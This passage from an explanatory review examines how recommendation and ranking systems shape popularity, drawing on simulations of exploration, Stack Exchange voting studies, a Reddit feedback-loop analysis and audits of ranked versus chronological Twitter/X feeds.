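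The simplest strategy always recommended the item that the model predicted the agent would like most. This can preserve mistakes. Suppose an agent would accept item A half the time and item B 70 per cent of the time, but the model's first estimate for B is 30 per cent. The system keeps recommending A, the agent's responses confirm the estimate for A, and the system never collects the data that would correct its estimate for B. The model also uses each agent's choices to predict what similar agents will like, so one mistake can affect many recommendations.

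Burghardt and Lerman found that an item's popularity under this strategy varied widely between repeated simulations with the same preferences. When they mixed in randomly chosen items, the model's predictions became more accurate and item popularity became more stable. The random items gave the model information about choices it would otherwise never have tested.

The system recommended one item at a time, so there was no list and no position bias. The simulation extends the argument about feedback to personalised recommendation, but it doesn't test the argument about list order. It shows that a system can produce unstable popularity by learning only from the items it recommended.

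Companies have tested this remedy, usually called exploration, on real users. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved some places on a large short-video platform for new and little-watched videos. They divided the videos as well as the users into two groups, because in an ordinary trial a video that became popular with one group of users would also be available to the other, hiding much of the benefit. Once a video had enough positive responses, it lost its reserved place and competed normally. Over the next three months, about 48 per cent more videos passed 10,000 positive responses in the exploration group than in the other.

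*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective form of exploration. The image-sharing site Pinterest picks out promising new items and gives them a temporary boost that shrinks as more people see them. In long-running comparisons with users who did not get these changes, engagement with little-seen items was 13 to 37 per cent higher, depending on the part of the site. The number of successful content providers nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but that figure has no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

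Both companies' results show that exploration helps more items find an audience. Neither ran parallel worlds under the same rule, so neither tested whether exploration also makes an item's popularity more repeatable, as it did in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation.

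## Evidence from working platforms

On a working site, better items tend to have higher positions and more votes, so records of ordinary use don't show which of these factors attracted the next vote. Studies of real sites need a way to separate their effects, and some have a much better one than others.

### Votes on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. By default, the answer with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) appears first. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina, Lerman and colleagues (2017) analysed voting in 250 of these communities between 2009 and 2014. The technical communities alone supplied about 28 million votes.

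The researchers used twelve attributes of an answer, including position, length and the writer's reputation, to predict whether it would get a vote. Position and the answer's share of all the words on the page were the strongest predictors, while reputation mattered little. They then tested the model on held-out votes from 2014. With many answers on the page, it ranked a chosen answer above an unchosen one about 90 per cent of the time. On the technical sites, position alone did almost as well as the full model, and better than a model based on scores, acceptance and reputation. Averaged over all votes, though, neither of these simpler models consistently beat the other.

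Burghardt and colleagues concluded that people rely more on shortcuts when they have more answers to read. But an answer's position on Stack Exchange also reflects earlier voters' opinions. If everyone read every answer carefully, the best answer would still rise to the top, and position would predict the next vote. The researchers call the pattern "consistent with, but not proof of" such shortcuts, and note that people who vote late, when a question has more answers, may simply be less careful.

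Their comparison of votes for the same answer before and after the asker accepted it is more informative. Voters favoured the answer more after acceptance, especially when there were many other answers. Acceptance can also move an answer up the page, so the endorsement may not explain all the extra votes, although the model does adjust for position.

### A change in how Stack Exchange ordered ties

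In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) found better evidence in a change to how Stack Exchange ordered answers with equal scores. Until August 2009, the site listed them from oldest to newest. After that, it ordered them randomly. The researchers could therefore see what happened to the older of two tied answers when it no longer always appeared above the newer one.

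On Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, the older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the vote under the old rule, which always put it first, than under the new one, which ordered the pair at random. With 15 answers on the page, it won about 45 per cent of the votes for the pair under the old rule and about 35 per cent under the new one. Random order puts it first half the time, so 35 per cent is the average of its share when first and its share when second. If it gets 45 per cent when first, it must get about 25 per cent when second, so moving up one place nearly doubles its share.

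The comparison assumes that voters didn't change for some other reason at the same time. Looking only at the six months on either side of the change led to the same conclusions. But tied answers are probably closer in quality than most, so position may matter more for them than usual. An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled questions that had few answers with those that had many.

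The researchers also ran an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers chose the best answers to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Each worker saw either two or eight answers per question, in random order. 270 workers saw no scores, and the other 228 saw made-up scores, with the highest always at the top. The workers who saw scores chose an answer from the top half of the list 58 per cent of the time when there were two answers and 68 per cent of the time when there were eight. Workers who saw no scores also favoured the top of a list of eight, but they preferred the second answer when there were two, and the researchers could not explain why.

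Once Burghardt and colleagues accounted for position, an answer's score made no measurable difference to its chance of being chosen. But the top answer always had the highest score, so the test in effect only compared a top answer with 90 votes to one with 60. Showing scores at all did strengthen workers' preference for the top answer, and they moved the mouse over lower answers about 5 per cent less often. In Hogg and Lerman's lists of science stories, which were not sorted by vote count, the stories with the highest counts did get extra votes.

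With two answers on the page, voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites favoured the first almost exactly as much as the workers did, even though only Stack Exchange put answers that earlier voters liked at the top. Because most questions have few answers, Burghardt and colleagues infer that position usually matters more than quality. With eight answers, Stack Exchange voters favoured the top one more strongly than the workers did, as they would if it were better.

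### An estimate using instrumental variables

In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) independently studied Stack Exchange using instrumental variables, a method economists often use when they can't run an experiment. An instrumental variable shifts the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. A coin toss that helped decide an answer's position would be ideal. Suppose that winning the toss moves answers up by half a place on average, and that winners average one more vote than losers. Moving up a full place is then worth two votes. Quality doesn't distort this estimate, because good answers are no more likely than bad ones to win the toss.

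Without random assignment, researchers have to find a substitute in the site's records. They can check that the substitute is related to position. But they can only argue that it affects votes solely through position and that nothing else influences both it and the votes, and if either assumption is false, the estimate will be wrong.

Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression on the same data understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The overstatement is what one would expect if good answers attract votes both early and late, because ordinary regression then includes the effect of quality in its estimate for early votes.

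These corrections support Lerman and her co-authors' view that position matters more than people had assumed and that vote counts matter less, but they don't eliminate the effect of early votes. They also raise the estimated effect of a writer's gold badge by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, which fits poorly with the small role that *The myopia of crowds* attributed to reputation.

### The feedback loop on Reddit

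In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for a feedback loop between votes and rank on Reddit's r/popular, which shows everyone the same posts in the same order. They recorded the top 100 every two minutes for 11 months and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. When a post had twice as many recent votes as another, its odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later were 161 per cent higher. Posts near the top also received comments faster, and activity fell sharply below rank 80.

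Interesting posts would produce much the same pattern even if rank had no effect on users. The related experiment with rotated Reddit posts is better evidence that position accounts for part of the pattern.

### From retweet order to engagement ranking

When the 2014 paper came out, Wu (2014) quoted Lerman in *Content Kingmaker* as saying that "Twitter does the right thing" by pushing newly retweeted posts to the top of followers' screens, which gave people another chance to discover them. Twitter soon stopped using this form of recency ordering as its standard timeline. In 2016 it introduced a personalised timeline that used machine learning to rank posts, and kept the chronological one as an option.

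*Auditing algorithmic bias on twitter* (2021), by Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, including Lerman, compared Twitter's personalised and chronological timelines using sock puppets, automated accounts that researchers set up to see what a site shows them. *Auditing the audits* (2024), a later study of audit methods, describes the set-up. In spring 2020, the team ran four pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair on the personalised timeline and the other on the chronological one. Each account followed 55 to 59 popular accounts that were either pro-science or anti-science on COVID-19. The sock puppets logged in six times a day and viewed at least 15 tweets each time, without liking or sharing anything.

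The personalised timelines contained older and more popular tweets, and a larger share came from a few of the followed accounts. Older tweets have had longer to collect likes, but Bartley reports on the project's web page, also called *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, that these tweets also ended up with more likes. This doesn't mean they were better, since Twitter probably gave them good positions in other people's timelines as well. Bartley adds that the audit was limited and found little of substance beyond these differences.

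*More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021), another audit from the same spring, found that Twitter's ranking increased the number of different accounts in the timeline. Both audits' results can be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a chronological timeline has three tweets from each of 10 accounts, while a ranked one has 16 tweets from one account and one tweet from each of 14 others. The ranked timeline has more accounts, but the tweets are split among them much less equally. The two teams' sock puppets also followed different kinds of accounts.

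Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman later ran about 30 sock puppets, all following the same people, for ten months in 2021 and 2022. Some liked tweets at random while others favoured one side of the science debate. Half of each group used one timeline and half used the other. This design helps separate the timeline's effect from the effect of a user's own behaviour, which the first audit left out.

### Audits of real users' feeds

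Sock puppets give researchers close control, but *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) points out that the findings may not hold for real people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) by collecting both the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same time, in February 2023. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side than the chronological feed did. These were not necessarily posts that the participants said they preferred.

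That last finding shows a limit of appeal, because appeal depends only on how people vote. A site could estimate every post's appeal perfectly, rank by it, and still show people things they would rather not see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined a similar gap in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared the values that posts expressed with how much the ranking amplified them, and traced the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

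*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used Milli and colleagues' data to see which accounts gained exposure from ranking. The study matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The US president's account, the next most widely seen, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones. A measure of how far exposure centred on the leading account was 0.24 for the chronological feeds and 0.46 for the ranked ones.

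Right-leaning accounts also gained more than left-leaning ones. The difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style, including how agitating the posts were. The adjustment suggests why right-leaning accounts gained more, but it doesn't change the finding that they did. Efstratiou and colleagues present this as a description of what users saw, not a strict test of cause.

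### What the baseline leaves out

All these audits use the chronological feed as their baseline, as did Twitter's 2021 study of political content. That feed depends on whom people follow, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich show how much amplification a comparison with this baseline can miss. They simulated 100 users with the same range of interests and gave some of them an undeserved boost in the ranking for 50 rounds. Users followed 5 per cent of the accounts they were shown, so the boosted accounts gained followers and began to appear more often in chronological feeds too.

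Lum and Lazovich then compared the two feeds with the boost still in place and measured no amplification. If the ranking had been fair until then, a large boost would have shown up as about four times as many views. A chronological baseline therefore measures only what ranking adds now, given whom people already follow, and not what the site's recommendations have added over the years.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, analysed the feeds of 18 sock puppets during the 2022 US midterm elections. The accounts the sock puppets followed predicted the political slant of their feeds better than the choice of timeline did. Half the original group had chosen whom to follow from Twitter's suggestions, so even their chronological feeds partly reflected Twitter's recommendations.

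Averages over all users can also mislead. *Auditing the audits* simulated ranked feeds for 6,363 Twitter accounts involved in French politics. Across all accounts, ranking seemed to favour the mainstream right over the mainstream left, but within each political group it favoured posts that matched the group's views. That explanation doesn't fit Twitter in early 2023, where Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

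The result can change sign depending on whether a study counts people or views. Suppose 40 of 100 users see a politician's tweets once each in chronological feeds, while in ranked feeds 20 users see them four times each. Ranking then halves the number of people reached but doubles the number of views, from 40 to 80.

### List position and selection

Lerman and Hogg showed everyone in their experiments the same 100 stories and changed only the order. A social media platform also chooses which posts to include in a feed. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of a platform like Twitter together write roughly 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred. The platform first picks a set of candidates and then ranks them.

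The two steps multiply. Suppose ranking raises a post's chance of appearing in a user's feed and also gives it a better position when it does appear:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the post appears | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Visibility if it appears | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Chance that the user sees it | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |

An audit that counts appearances would report threefold amplification and miss the effect of position. Most of the Twitter results above, including the figures for Musk, are based on such counts, so they provide little evidence about position bias in Lerman and Hogg's sense. The distinction between appearance and position is less clear in a long feed, because a post far below the point where people stop scrolling is effectively absent.

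Posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow are even harder to assess. A chronological feed of followed accounts contains none of these posts, so calculating the usual ratio would mean dividing by zero. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) studied them using 120 sock puppets and more than 9 million posts around the 2024 US election.

Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Impacts of Personalization on Social Network Exposure*, isolated the effect of ordering by sorting the same set of archived Twitter posts by different rules. They measured "exposure bias", the gap between how common a group of people seems in users' feeds and how common it really is. If 15 per cent of users belong to a group but 25 per cent of what people see comes from it, the bias is 0.10. Some of this gap exists before any ranking, because some people post more or have more followers.

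Simpler personalised rankings produced more exposure bias than chronological order, popularity ordering or a ranking based on deep learning. How far people scrolled also affected the bias, as one would expect if order decides what they reach. In a related comparison, *Measuring the Echo-Chamber Phenomenon Through Exposure Bias* (Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman, 2024) found more bias under several types of personalised ranking than under chronological or popularity ordering, so the advantage of deep learning may depend on the set-up.

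Popularity ordering did badly in the 2014 experiment but does well by this measure. Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2023), in *Evaluating content exposure bias in social networks*, found significantly less exposure bias with it than with chronological order. The two results are compatible because a feed can represent groups of people in fair proportion while most of the attention still goes to posts that became popular early by chance.
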